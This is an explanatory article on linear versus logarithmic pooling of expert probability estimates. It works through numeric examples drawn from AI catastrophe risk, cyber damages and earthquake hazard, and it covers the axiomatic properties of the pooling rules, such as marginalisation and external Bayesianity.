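# Linear and Logarithmic Pooling of Expert Risk Estimates, and the Case for Publishing Each Expert's Judgment

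## What does it mean to pool expert probability distributions?

Opinion pooling combines several people's probability judgments about one question into a single set of probabilities. Risk analysts use it when a decision depends on something nobody has been able to measure, such as the failure rate of a rarely tested reactor component or the damage a new technology might do. The two most common formulas in the literature are the linear pool, which takes an ordinary average of the experts' probabilities, and the logarithmic pool, which takes a geometric average and then rescales it so that the probabilities sum to one. Given the same judgments, the two formulas can produce probabilities that differ by a factor of ten or more.

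Analysts turn to experts on AI risk because they can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe by counting past cases, as an insurer can with car accidents. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes AI risk as a field of rare events, in which methods built on long-run frequencies often do not apply. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the scarcity of historical data as the reason for using expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which experts state their uncertainty as numbers. The panels can be small. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) remarked that few people know both a risk domain and AI development, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) drew on nine cybersecurity experts. Even nine experts will usually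 give different answers, so someone has to decide which figure to report.

Clemen and Winkler (1999) give the classic overview of that decision in *Combining probability distributions from experts in risk analysis*. Their reason for consulting several experts is to obtain as much information as possible, and they say that the combined distribution can ideally summarize the current state of expert opinion. That is an ideal because the same opinions can be summarized in several quite different ways. They also hold that no single process is best in all circumstances.

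### What one expert supplies

For a yes/no event, an expert supplies one probability. For a quantity such as deaths or dollars, the expert's judgment is a distribution. Few people can draw one freehand, so the analyst asks for several points, such as the median and the 95th percentile, and fits a curve through them. The expert thinks the true value is equally likely to be above or below the median and has a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th percentile.

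The outer percentiles are less reliable than they look. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, reports asking course participants about a taxi journey that should take 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, while others first gave a "plausible" upper limit that they were almost sure of not exceeding. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people asked for a 95% bound may just give a value that feels safely high.

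The mean is a different matter again, and for skewed distributions it can lie far above the median. Suppose two experts estimate the damage that AI-assisted attacks on one industry will cause next year. Expert A puts the median at $10 million and the 95th percentile at $100 million. Expert B puts the median at $1 billion and the 95th percentile at $100 billion. Suppose also that both distributions are lognormal, so that the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve. Then

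mean = median × exp(σ²/2), with σ = ln(95th percentile ÷ median) ÷ 1.645.

For Expert A, σ is about 1.4 and the mean is $27 million, or 2.7 times the median. For Expert B, σ is about 2.8 and the mean is $50 billion, or 50 times the median. Expert B therefore believes there is a 92% chance that the damage will fall below Expert B's own mean. This is consistent because a few very bad outcomes pull the mean up. The expected loss is the mean, so the shape of the upper tail can affect it more than the expert's median does.

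### The linear pool and the logarithmic pool

Both pools give each of the n experts a weight, written w₁ to wₙ. The weights are never negative and sum to one, so each is that expert's share of the influence. Analysts usually weight the experts equally, though some set the weights by how well each expert did on test questions with known answers.

The linear pool gives an event A the probability

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

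where P₁(A) is the first expert's probability for the event, and so on. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace this rule to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace. For a continuous quantity the same average applies to the experts' densities, the curves that show how thickly each spreads probability over the possible values. Statisticians call the result a mixture, because one can simulate it by picking an expert at random, with chances equal to the weights, and then drawing a value from that expert's distribution. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, call linear pooling the most frequently used method across a wide range of fields, including meteorology, economics and medical diagnosis.

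The logarithmic pool multiplies where the linear pool adds. It gives each outcome ω the probability

P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ,

where c is whatever constant makes the probabilities of all the outcomes sum to one. For a continuous quantity, densities again take the place of probabilities. The formula applies to the most finely divided outcomes on the list, and the probability of any broader event comes from adding those up afterwards. It also needs every expert to give every outcome some probability above zero. A single zero would force the pooled probability of that outcome to zero whatever the other experts thought, and if each outcome drew a zero from somebody there would be nothing left to rescale.

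*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example with three kinds of weather. One forecaster assigns 60% to sun, 36% to cloud and 4% to rain; another assigns 75%, 5% and 20%. Those are odds of 15:9:1 and 15:1:4. Taking the geometric mean for each outcome gives 15:3:2, or 75%, 15% and 10%. A linear pool with equal weights would give 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%.

For a yes/no event the logarithmic pool reduces to the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Take two experts who put the chance of some disaster at 1% and 20%, with equal weights. The linear pool is (1% + 20%) ÷ 2, or 10.5%. For the logarithmic pool:

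- 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 20% is odds of 1 to 4.
- The product of the odds is 1/99 × 1/4 = 1/396, and its square root is about 1/19.9.
- Odds of 1 to 19.9 correspond to a probability of 1 ÷ 20.9, or about 4.8%.

An analyst who takes the geometric mean of the two probabilities and forgets to rescale gets 4.5%. The error is small here but grows as the probabilities get larger. In the logarithmic pool, weights are exponents on the odds. If the first expert gets three quarters of the weight, the linear pool falls to 5.75% and the logarithmic pool to 2.2%.

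Working in odds is more than a convenience, because when a person updates by Bayes' rule, the evidence adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of their odds. Neyman explains that if the experts began from a common starting point, the logarithmic pool is the opinion of a hypothetical expert whose evidence had the average strength of everyone's. The linear pool suits a case where one of the experts is right and the reader cannot tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, starts from roughly that position, with a reader who is inclined to trust the experts. For experts at 1% and 10%, the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%, and the essay recommends the plain average, 5.5%.

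### Four operations that reports confuse

For a quantity, unlike a yes/no event, an analyst can average the experts' values as well as their probabilities, so "we averaged the experts' distributions" is ambiguous. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of half a century of work on the subject, describes the linear pool as vertical because it averages the experts' probabilities that the damage will stay below each dollar value. Quantile averaging is horizontal, which means it averages the experts' dollar values at each percentile.

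The pooled estimate for Experts A and B above depends heavily on this choice. The median of their linear pool is $46 million, because Expert A gives an 86% chance that the damage will stay below that figure, Expert B gives a 14% chance, and the average is 50%. Quantile averaging instead takes the midpoint of their medians, $10 million and $1 billion, which is $505 million. The table shows the results of four operations, all with equal weights.

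| Damage in $ million | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Expert B | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Linear pool (average of probabilities) | 1.5 | 46 | 36,000 |
| Logarithmic pool (geometric average of densities) | 1.4 | 25 | 460 |
| Quantile averaging | 5.5 | 505 | 50,050 |
| Geometric mean of each percentile | 3.2 | 100 | 3,200 |

The last row shows the geometric mean of the experts' percentiles, which is quantile averaging carried out on the logarithm of the damage. The logarithmic pool also averages on a log scale, but it takes the geometric average of the experts' densities. The two methods agree when the experts' lognormal curves are equally wide. Here Expert A's curve is half as wide as Expert B's on the log scale, so the logarithmic pool is closer to Expert A's more confident estimate even at equal weights, and its median is $25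 million. The geometric mean of the percentiles does not give the more confident expert extra weight, and its median is $100 million. Unlike the two pools, quantile averaging gives different answers depending on whether the experts' figures are in dollars or log dollars.

Quantile averaging also ignores how far apart the experts are when it sets the width of the combined interval. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that on the original scale it has the same mean as the linear pool but a lower variance. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains intuitively that the result is the average of the experts' medians, surrounded by an interval whose width is the average of the experts' widths. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) gives an example with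 two bell curves, one centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the other on 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The linear pool keeps both peaks, while quantile averaging with equal weights produces a single bell curve centred on 2. That value is four standard deviations from the first expert's centre and two from the second's, so both experts considered it unlikely.

Analysts use quantile averaging anyway, partly because it is easy. If experts report only their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, an analyst can average those directly, whereas linear or logarithmic pooling requires a further modelling choice about how to fill in the rest of each expert's distribution. Cooke notes that quantile averaging is often used to summarise data without adding assumptions, and that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined epidemic forecasts, adopted it.

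A common alternative to all of these is to report the median estimate. If five experts give 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 40%, the median is 2%, the logarithmic pool is 2.3% and the linear pool is 9.6%. If the most worried expert moves from 40% to 90%, the linear pool roughly doubles, to 19.6%, while the median stays at 2%. This stability is useful if the outlying expert is confused, but not if that expert knows something the others don't. Also, medians taken separately for a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes may not add up to 100%.

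### Formulas and discussion

The methods described so far are what O'Hagan calls mathematical aggregation, in which experts answer separately and a formula combines their answers. In behavioural aggregation, the experts talk and agree on a distribution as a group. The main example is the Sheffield method. Experts first write down their judgments privately. A facilitator then reveals these judgments and leads a discussion of why they differ. Finally, the group agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer of the discussion would hold. Discussion lets experts share what they know, which a formula cannot do. But junior members may defer, a forceful speaker may dominate, and the search for agreement can itself make the group overconfident.

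The Delphi method falls between group discussion and purely mathematical pooling. Experts answer anonymously in rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers before revising their own. Delphi need not produce a consensus, though people often describe it as a way of building one, and when it elicits full distributions, somebody still has to apply a pooling rule to the final round. The same is true of the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a two-round variant with more open discussion, which Murray and colleagues use for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

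Most real procedures combine mathematical and behavioural methods, a possibility Clemen and Winkler noted. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put 272 experts through three Delphi rounds and then reported panel means of the experts' probability distributions, which amounts to a linear pool with equal weights. The mean for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years, assuming business as usual, was 21.5%. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings about what a question means and spread information around the panel, but a formula combines the judgments that still differ after the last round.

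O'Hagan asks of a pooled distribution, "Whose probability distribution is this?" It need not match the belief of anyone on the panel, and even a negotiated distribution may be one that no member quite believes. Dietrich and List distinguish a consensus, in which every member adopts the collective probabilities as their own, from a compromise, in which members keep their own opinions and use the collective ones only when they represent the group or act on its behalf. Applying a formula to the final answers of a divided panel gives a compromise. The experts at 1% and 20% may both still think that the linear pool of 10.5% and the logarithmic pool of 4.8% are wrong.

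## How does the choice of rule move the mean and the tails?

When experts nearly agree, the choice of pool hardly matters. If two experts estimate 1% and 2%, the linear pool is 1.5% and the logarithmic pool is 1.4%. The results differ more when the estimates span several powers of ten, because different experts then have the most influence on each pool.

### Four experts and one yes/no event

Suppose four experts put the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and the analyst weights them equally. The linear pool is the average of these probabilities, 2.8%. The logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1 to 9, 1 to 99, 1 to 999 and 1 to 9,999, and the fourth root of their product is about 1 to 307, a probability of 0.32%. The linear pool is almost nine times as high.

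The next table shows what happens when one expert leaves the panel or changes an answer.

| Panel | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| All four experts | 2.8% | 0.32% |
| Without the 10% expert | 0.37% | 0.10% |
| Without the 0.01% expert | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Lowest answer becomes 1 in 100 million | 2.8% | 0.033% |
| Lowest answer becomes zero | 2.8% | 0 |

In the linear pool, each expert contributes their probability multiplied by their weight. The 10% expert contributes 2.5%, which is 90% of the total, and the pool can't fall below 2.5% whatever the other three believe. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare linear pooling to a random dictatorship. Here the most worried expert would be the dictator a quarter of the time.

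The logarithmic pool responds to the ratio by which an expert's answer changes. As long as the probabilities are small, any expert who changes their answer by a factor of ten changes the pool by the fourth root of ten, about 1.8. Removing the highest expert cuts the pool to about a third, and removing the lowest roughly triples it. But an expert at 10% has little room to go up, while an expert at 0.01% can go down without limit. Moving from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, a factor of 10,000, cuts the pool tenfold. Yet both answers probably mean "practically never" to most people, and it's hard to see what experience would help an expert choose between them.

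So for rare events, high outliers dominate the linear pool, and extreme low outliers can dominate the logarithmic pool. Engineers who track moving objects with several sensors face a similar trade-off. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham et al., 2022) reports that logarithmic pooling is more sensitive to missed detections, where one sensor fails to register a real object, while linear pooling is more sensitive to clutter, where a sensor registers something that isn't there.

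*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of averages with an adjustable exponent r, which includes rules between the linear and logarithmic pools. Setting r to 1 gives the linear pool, and letting it shrink to 0 gives the logarithmic pool. At r = ½, the analyst averages the square roots of the probabilities, squares the result and rescales, which gives 1.3% for the four-expert panel. The four answers give the analyst no reason to prefer one exponent over another.

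### Zeros and near-zeros

The zero in the last row of the table would have the same effect even if the expert who gave it had only 1% of the weight. Razafindralambo and colleagues describe the linear pool as a logical "or", because an outcome gets a nonzero probability if at least one expert gives it one, and the logarithmic pool as a logical "and", because every expert must do so.

The same applies to ranges of a continuous quantity. Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, point out that the pooled distribution covers only the values that every expert considers possible. If one expert's distribution stops at $1 billion of damage, the pool assigns zero probability to $2 billion, whatever the others think. They suggest that an analyst can use outside considerations to exclude an expert whose range is too narrow. This is sensible,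 but it means the analyst chooses the panel after seeing the experts' answers.

Another remedy is to replace zeros with a small floor, but the result then depends on the floor, which no expert on the panel chose. If the fourth expert says zero and the analyst substitutes 1 in a million, the logarithmic pool is 0.10%. If the analyst substitutes 1 in 100 million, it is 0.033%.

This sensitivity is useful when the low answer rests on real knowledge. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One forecaster has nearly ruled out Bed 1 and gives the beds 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. The other has nearly ruled out Bed 2 and gives them 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Their combined evidence points strongly to Bed 3. The logarithmic pool assigns 94.6% to that bed, while the linear pool leaves it at 49.98%.

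A yes/no example in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) is harder to judge. One expert says 0.1% and the other says 50%, so the logarithmic pool is about 3% and the linear pool is about 25%. The 3% seems reasonable, and may even be too high, if the second expert said "50%" to mean "no idea", but it is far too low if that expert has seen a specific danger that the first has missed. An analyst can't tell which is the case from the two numbers alone.

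### The same panel over a century

The logarithmic pool gives a lower risk than the linear pool when every expert puts the event below 50%, and a higher risk when every expert puts it above 50%. A longer time horizon can be enough to reverse the order.

Suppose each of the four experts believes their yearly probability applies independently to each of the next hundred years. Their probabilities of at least one catastrophe in that time are 99.997%, 63%, 9.5% and 1.0%. The linear pool is 43% and the logarithmic pool is 74%. The first expert gives a century without a catastrophe a 1 in 38,000 chance, and this near-zero probability raises the logarithmic pool just as the 1 in 100 million lowered it.

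The order of pooling and compounding also matters. An analyst who pools the yearly figures and then compounds them over a century gets 94% from the linear pool and 28% from the logarithmic pool. Compounding a fixed 2.8% a year ignores the evidence from years that pass without a catastrophe. After twenty such years, the expert who said 10% would look much less credible, and the risk for the twenty-first year should be lower. Pooling the century figures linearly accounts for this, because each expert's yearly rate is compounded separately before the results are averaged.

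### Two experts and an uncertain frequency

Experts on rare accidents are often unsure of the yearly frequency, so each gives a distribution over possible frequencies. Suppose Expert C's median is 1 in 100,000 and Expert D's is 1 in 1,000. Both distributions are lognormal with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log₁₀ scale, so each expert gives about a two-in-three chance that the true frequency is within a factor of 3.2 of their median. The table gives frequencies as events per 10,000 years.

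| | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance that the frequency exceeds 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert C | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.003% |
| Expert D | 10 | 19 | 66 | 50% |
| Linear pool | 1 | 9.8 | 44 | 25% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1 | 1.9 | 6.6 | 2.3% |

Both pools have a median of 1 in 10,000, so reporting only medians would hide the difference between them. The means differ by a factor of five, the 95th percentiles by a factor of almost seven, and the chances of exceeding 1 in 1,000 by a factor of eleven. The gap keeps growing further into the tail, and the linear pool gives a 1.1% chance that the frequency exceeds 1 in 100, about 360 times the logarithmic pool's figure.

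Expert D accounts for nearly all of the linear pool's upper tail. The pool's mean is half of D's mean plus a negligible amount from C, and its chance of exceeding 1 in 1,000 is half of D's. Since practically all of C's distribution lies below the pool's 95th percentile, that percentile is D's 90th.

The pools also differ in the middle. Each expert gives a 16% chance that the frequency is within a factor of 3.2 of 1 in 10,000, and so does the linear pool. The logarithmic pool gives 68%, so it puts most of its probability in a range that both experts thought unlikely. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of practice in clinical trials, cites this behaviour as a reason analysts often prefer linear pooling when experts' distributions barely overlap.

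The linear pool has two humps instead, one around each expert's median. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which models the risk that attackers exploit software flaws, treats this as an advantage because disagreement is preserved "rather than averaged away". But the model uses a single number for how well a security control works. It computes the mean and median of the pool, both with equal weights and with weights based on the experts' self-rated expertise, and uses the lowest of the four as a cautious estimate. This step discards much of the disagreement that the pool preserved.

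### Where the disagreement goes

On the log₁₀ scale the two experts' curves are ordinary bell curves, and the difference between the pools comes down to two short formulas. Write μᵢ for the centre of expert i's curve, σᵢ² for its variance and wᵢ for the expert's weight. The linear pool has

centre = Σ wᵢμᵢ

variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − centre)².

The first term of the variance is the average of the experts' own variances. The second is the variance between the experts' centres. For two equally weighted experts, Cooke reduces the second term to (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4. Experts C and D have centres at −5 and −3 and variances of 0.25 each, so the pooled variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and four fifths of it comes from their disagreement.

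The logarithmic pool of bell curves is a single bell curve, with

1/variance = Σ wᵢ/σᵢ²

centre = variance × Σ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ².

The logarithmic pool averages the experts' precisions, where precision is the reciprocal of the variance. The pool's variance therefore does not depend on the distance between the experts' centres. Experts C and D both have a precision of 4, so the pool also has a precision of 4 and a variance of 0.25, the same as each expert's.

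Taking logarithms shows why. The logarithm of a bell curve is an upside-down parabola, and the logarithmic pool averages these parabolas. The result is another parabola, whose curvature is the average of the original curvatures wherever the original peaks were. The distance between the peaks does affect the new parabola's height, but the last step of the rule removes this effect by rescaling the curve so that the probabilities sum to one.

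For C and D, the area under the geometric average of the two curves is only 0.135, so the analyst has to multiply the averaged curve by 7.4 to bring its area to 1. With two equally weighted experts, the area before rescaling is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a standard measure of how much their distributions overlap. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions, and an analyst who computes the logarithmic pool gets it without further calculation. *bayprior* (2026), software for eliciting experts' prior distributions, reports the coefficient as a measure of agreement. According to its documentation, when the value is low, pooling may hide a real disagreement that should be reported separately.

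If the experts move further apart, with C's median falling to 1 in a million and D's rising to 1 in 100, the logarithmic pool doesn't change. The linear pool's mean rises tenfold, to 97 events per 10,000 years, and its chance of exceeding 1 in 1,000 rises from 25% to 49%.

Koliander and colleagues caution anyone using the linear formulas as a shortcut that a mixture of bell curves can have several peaks, so its mean and variance don't fully describe it. Fitting one lognormal curve to the log-scale centre of −4 and variance of 1.25 would give a mean of about 27 events per 10,000 years, but the linear pool's true mean is 9.8.

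### Should disagreement widen the pool?

Knüppel and Krüger find that if the experts' own variances are right on average, the disagreement term makes the linear pool too wide, and removing it improves forecasts of inflation. For any true value, the average of the experts' squared errors equals the squared error of their average forecast plus the disagreement term. So if each expert's variance correctly describes that expert's own errors, the expected squared error of the average forecast is the average variance minus the disagreement term, but the linear pool adds that term instead of subtracting it.

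That argument depends on the experts knowing how wrong they are likely to be, and Experts C and D can't both be judging this well. The average of their squared errors on the log₁₀ scale is at least 1 whatever the true frequency is, which is four times the variance they both state. Even if the truth is exactly halfway between them, each has missed by two standard deviations, and each thought a miss that large was less than 5% likely. Disagreement this large is strong evidence that someone on the panel is overconfident, so the case for keeping the disagreement term seems much stronger here than for a panel of inflation forecasters whose ranges mostly overlap.

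The logarithmic pool still has the advantage of not counting the same evidence twice. It averages the experts' precisions, whereas a rule that treated the experts as independent sources of data would add them. If two experts give the same distribution, the pool therefore returns that distribution rather than a narrower one. Engineers call the same formula covariance intersection and, as Koliander and colleagues explain, use it to avoid understating the uncertainty of a combined estimate. However, it gives no protection when every expert's stated range is too narrow.

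### When one expert is more confident

So far C and D have been equally confident. In the next example, Expert C is very confident, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and Expert D is very unsure, with a standard deviation of 1. Their medians stay at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and their weights stay equal. The table adds the log-scale version of quantile averaging, and its units are again events per 10,000 years.

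| | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance that the frequency exceeds 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.25 | 71 | 191 | 25% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.000002% |
| Log-scale quantile averaging | 1 | 2.8 | 11 | 5.5% |

Expert C's precision is 16 and Expert D's is 1, so C has sixteen times as much influence on the centre of the logarithmic pool. That centre is (16 × −5 + 1 × −3) ÷ 17, or −4.88, which is close to C's own centre of −5. Expert D gave a 50% chance that the frequency exceeds 1 in 1,000, but after pooling with C the chance is about 2 in 100 million. The term "equal weights" is therefore misleading. To give the two experts equal influence on the centre, the analyst would have to cut C's weight to 1/17.

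Quantile averaging on the log scale puts the centre at −4, midway between the two experts' centres. In one of Cooke's examples, quantile averaging gives a more concentrated result than the logarithmic pool, but with normal distributions the logarithmic pool is never wider. Here its standard deviation is 0.34, compared with 0.625 for quantile averaging.

The linear pool's median is close to C's, but its mean is nearly 300 times its median because of Expert D's long upper tail. An expert who admits to knowing little can thus affect the linear pool's mean more than a well-informed colleague does, yet have almost no influence on the logarithmic pool. Neither result seems a good way to treat experts who state their uncertainty, and both make it important to find out whether the confident expert's confidence is justified.

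The logarithmic pool is also less reassuring than the linear pool when the two experts' standard deviations are swapped. If D's is 0.25 and C's is 1, the logarithmic pool's mean is 10.4 events per 10,000 years and the linear pool's is 6.6.

### Limits that fall between the two answers

These differences matter most when the pooled figure is compared with a limit. Suppose a regulator will allow an activity only if the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1%. The four-expert panel's estimate fails this test under the linear pool, at 2.8%, and passes under the logarithmic pool, at 0.32%. The choice of pool can also decide the result when the experts are equally confident, as C and D are. Their pooled mean frequency is 9.8 events per 10,000 years under the linear pool and 1.9 under the logarithmic pool, so only the logarithmic pool meets a limit of 5. The same is true if the regulator requires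 95% confidence that the frequency is below 1 event per 1,000 years, since the linear pool gives only 75% confidence and the logarithmic pool almost 98%.

The two rules can also give opposite results in an economic test. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 billion and a safety measure that reliably prevents it costs $100 million a year. The expected loss is $278 million a year with the linear pool and $32 million with the logarithmic pool, so the measure is worth buying only under the linear pool. Koliander and colleagues note that an expected value under the linear pool is always the weighted average of the experts' expected values. A decision maker who wants to average the experts' expected losses is therefore already using the linear pool, perhaps unknowingly.

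A limit also gives experts a reason to exaggerate. Under the linear pool with four experts, any one of them can push the panel over a 1% limit by answering above 4%. Under the logarithmic pool, the original panel fails a 0.2% limit but passes if the least worried expert lowers their estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million. Honest experts can have the same effects without intending to.

Earthquake analysts have dealt with this for decades, and they often show how much outliers affect the average. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps* average the hazard over many alternative models, called branches, and warn that this average "can be dominated by outlier branches". The maps also show the ratio of the mean to the median and the percentile at which the mean falls. When C and D are equally confident, the mean of their linear pool is 9.8 times the median and falls at the 75th percentile. When C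 is the confident one, the mean is about 280 times the median and falls at the 90th percentile. Another check is to leave one contributor out. In *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992), the US Department of Energy plotted the mean hazard at its Savannah River Site with and without a single input, labelled LLNL-AE5.

Rankings may be more robust than absolute figures. The US National Academies describe two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the eastern United States. Both ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but their mean hazards for particular sites differed greatly, and one study's were consistently higher. The studies differed in more than their averaging, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the pooling rule. Still, a regulator who only needed to know which plants to inspect first could have used either study, while one with a fixed limit on the mean could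 have passed a plant using one study and failed it using the other.

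## What does each rule guarantee, and why can none have every good property?

Analysts can also choose a pool before seeing any answers, by asking what each rule guarantees. Dietrich and List describe this as the axiomatic method, in which analysts list the properties a good rule should have and then find the rules that have them. The table compares the two pools on six such properties, assuming fixed weights and at least two experts with nonzero weight.

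| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting an event into finer outcomes doesn't change its probability (marginalisation) | Yes | No |
| An event's pooled probability stays within the experts' range | Yes | Only with two outcomes |
| If every expert gives the same distribution, the pool returns it | Yes | Yes |
| Shared evidence has the same effect before and after pooling (external Bayesianity) | No | Yes |
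| Events that every expert considers independent stay independent | No | Not always |
| The ratio between two outcomes depends only on the experts' ratios for them | No | Yes |

No rule that returns a single distribution can have every property in the table unless it simply copies one expert.

### Splitting a catastrophe into kinds

Suppose two experts each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10.1%. The first gives 10% to a biological catastrophe and 0.1% to a cyber one, and the second reverses these figures. For simplicity, we assume that at most one of the two catastrophes can happen.

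If the analyst asks only whether there will be a catastrophe, both pools give 10.1%. If the analyst asks about the two kinds separately, the linear pool gives 5.05% to each, so the total is still 10.1%. The logarithmic pool first takes geometric means, which are 1% for each kind (from 10% and 0.1%) and 89.9% for no catastrophe. These sum to 91.9%, and rescaling them to sum to 100% makes the chance of a catastrophe 2.2%.

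Splitting can also raise the logarithmic figure. Suppose the analyst splits only the safe outcome, into fast and slow AI progress. One expert gives these 80% and 9.9%, and the other gives 9.9% and 80%. Both experts therefore give catastrophe 10.1%, but the logarithmic pool gives it 15.2%. Before rescaling, the pool gives a split event the sum of the geometric averages of its parts. That sum equals the geometric average of the experts' totals for the event if they divide it in the same proportions, and is smaller otherwise. The side that the experts divide differently therefore loses probability to the other side.

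The earlier example of Experts C and D shows the same effect. When their curves were equally wide, the logarithmic pool gave a 2.3% chance that the accident frequency exceeds 1 in 1,000. An analyst who had asked only about that threshold would have pooled the two experts' probabilities, 0.003% and 50%, and reported about 0.6%. The linear pool gives 25% either way.

Dietrich and List point out that marginalisation protects a panel from agenda manipulation. Whoever writes the questionnaire cannot change the linear pool's probability of snow by adding a question about hail. With the logarithmic pool, two reports using the same experts could give different totals because one listed more kinds of harm.

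But the experts' views about the parts can be relevant to the whole. Dietrich and List ask why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on what people think of that combination, and not on what they think of snow and wind separately. In the catastrophe example, each expert considers the other's main danger very unlikely. If both have good reasons, each knows something reassuring that the other doesn't, and 2.2% is more sensible than it looks. If the first expert is a biologist who wrote 0.1% for cyber without much thought, 2.2% is far too low. The second explanation seems more likely on a panel of specialists, so I would not want the total to depend on estimates like that 0.1%.

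The logarithmic pool has a different guarantee, which concerns ratios. Suppose the second expert becomes ten times less worried about everything and gives 0.01% to biology and 1% to cyber. The logarithmic pool still makes the two kinds equally likely, because neither expert's ratio between them has changed. The linear pool now makes biology nine times as likely as cyber, so its ranking of the dangers depends on which expert is more worried overall. *Combining probability distributions* (De Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2015) calls the logarithmic pool's guarantee relative propensity consistency, and reports a proof that with three or more outcomes only the logarithmic pool has it.

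### Why only the linear pool has the marginalisation property

Marginalisation is equivalent to eventwise independence, meaning that an event's pooled probability depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List set out the main theorem, which Aczél and Wagner proved in 1980 and McConway in 1981. If there are at least three outcomes, linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation, the third property in the table.

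The proof starts with a function D that turns the experts' probabilities for an event into the pooled probability. If two outcomes can't both happen, the pooled probability that one or the other happens must equal the sum of their separate pooled probabilities. So D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y), where x and y list the experts' probabilities for the two outcomes. The only functions of probabilities that satisfy this equation are weighted sums, and unanimity preservation makes the weights sum to one.

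The theorem needs both conditions. With only two outcomes there is nothing to merge, so the logarithmic pool also has the marginalisation property. Without unanimity preservation, an analyst could mix the experts' average with a fixed distribution that no expert supplied, and the result would still have that property.

The theorem also rules out giving each specialist more weight on their own subject, which many panels would like to do. Suppose the analyst gives the first expert three quarters of the weight on biology and the second three quarters on cyber. Each kind of catastrophe then gets 7.5%, for a total of 15%, but both experts' own totals are 10.1%, so any weighted average of them is too. Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, suggest pooling certain basic events first and deriving the rest from them. An analyst who treats the two kinds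 as basic would publish 15%, which is consistent but higher than either expert's total.

### Evidence that arrives before or after pooling

Suppose two experts put the chance that a new AI system has some dangerous ability at 50% and 1%. A test then gives a result that both consider ten times as likely if the system has the ability as if it doesn't. The experts update to 90.9% and 9.2%, and the linear pool of these is 50%. But if the analyst pools the original estimates first, the result is 25.5%, and updating that on the test result gives 77%.

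The logarithmic pool gives 50% whether the analyst pools or updates first. Pooling first gives 9.1%, or odds of about 1 to 10, and the test result raises these to about even. The order doesn't matter as long as the weights sum to one, because evidence that multiplies every expert's odds by ten then also multiplies their weighted geometric mean by ten. If the analyst gives both experts a weight of 1, pooling first gives 9.2% and updating first gives 50%, because updating first counts the test twice. An analyst who extremises a pool by raising its odds to a power also loses the guarantee, because this multiplies the weights by that power and they no longer sum to one.

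This property is external Bayesianity, and it matters for any report people will use for more than a few weeks. A reader who updates the published linear pool on the new test gets 77%, while the panel would report 50% if it met again. Dietrich and List worry that somebody could influence the pooled figure by choosing when to release information. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, give the example of a company whose liability depends on how likely its board thought an injury was. If the order of pooling and updating changes the board's probability, the board can reasonably object to the verdict.

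Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that a good rule must be externally Bayesian. They imagine Daniel and Fang, two equally good judges of horse races. Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. When both learn that Sugar won, Daniel seems to deserve more weight in predicting today's race, but external Bayesianity, as Elkin and Pettigrew read it, requires the weights to stay fixed.

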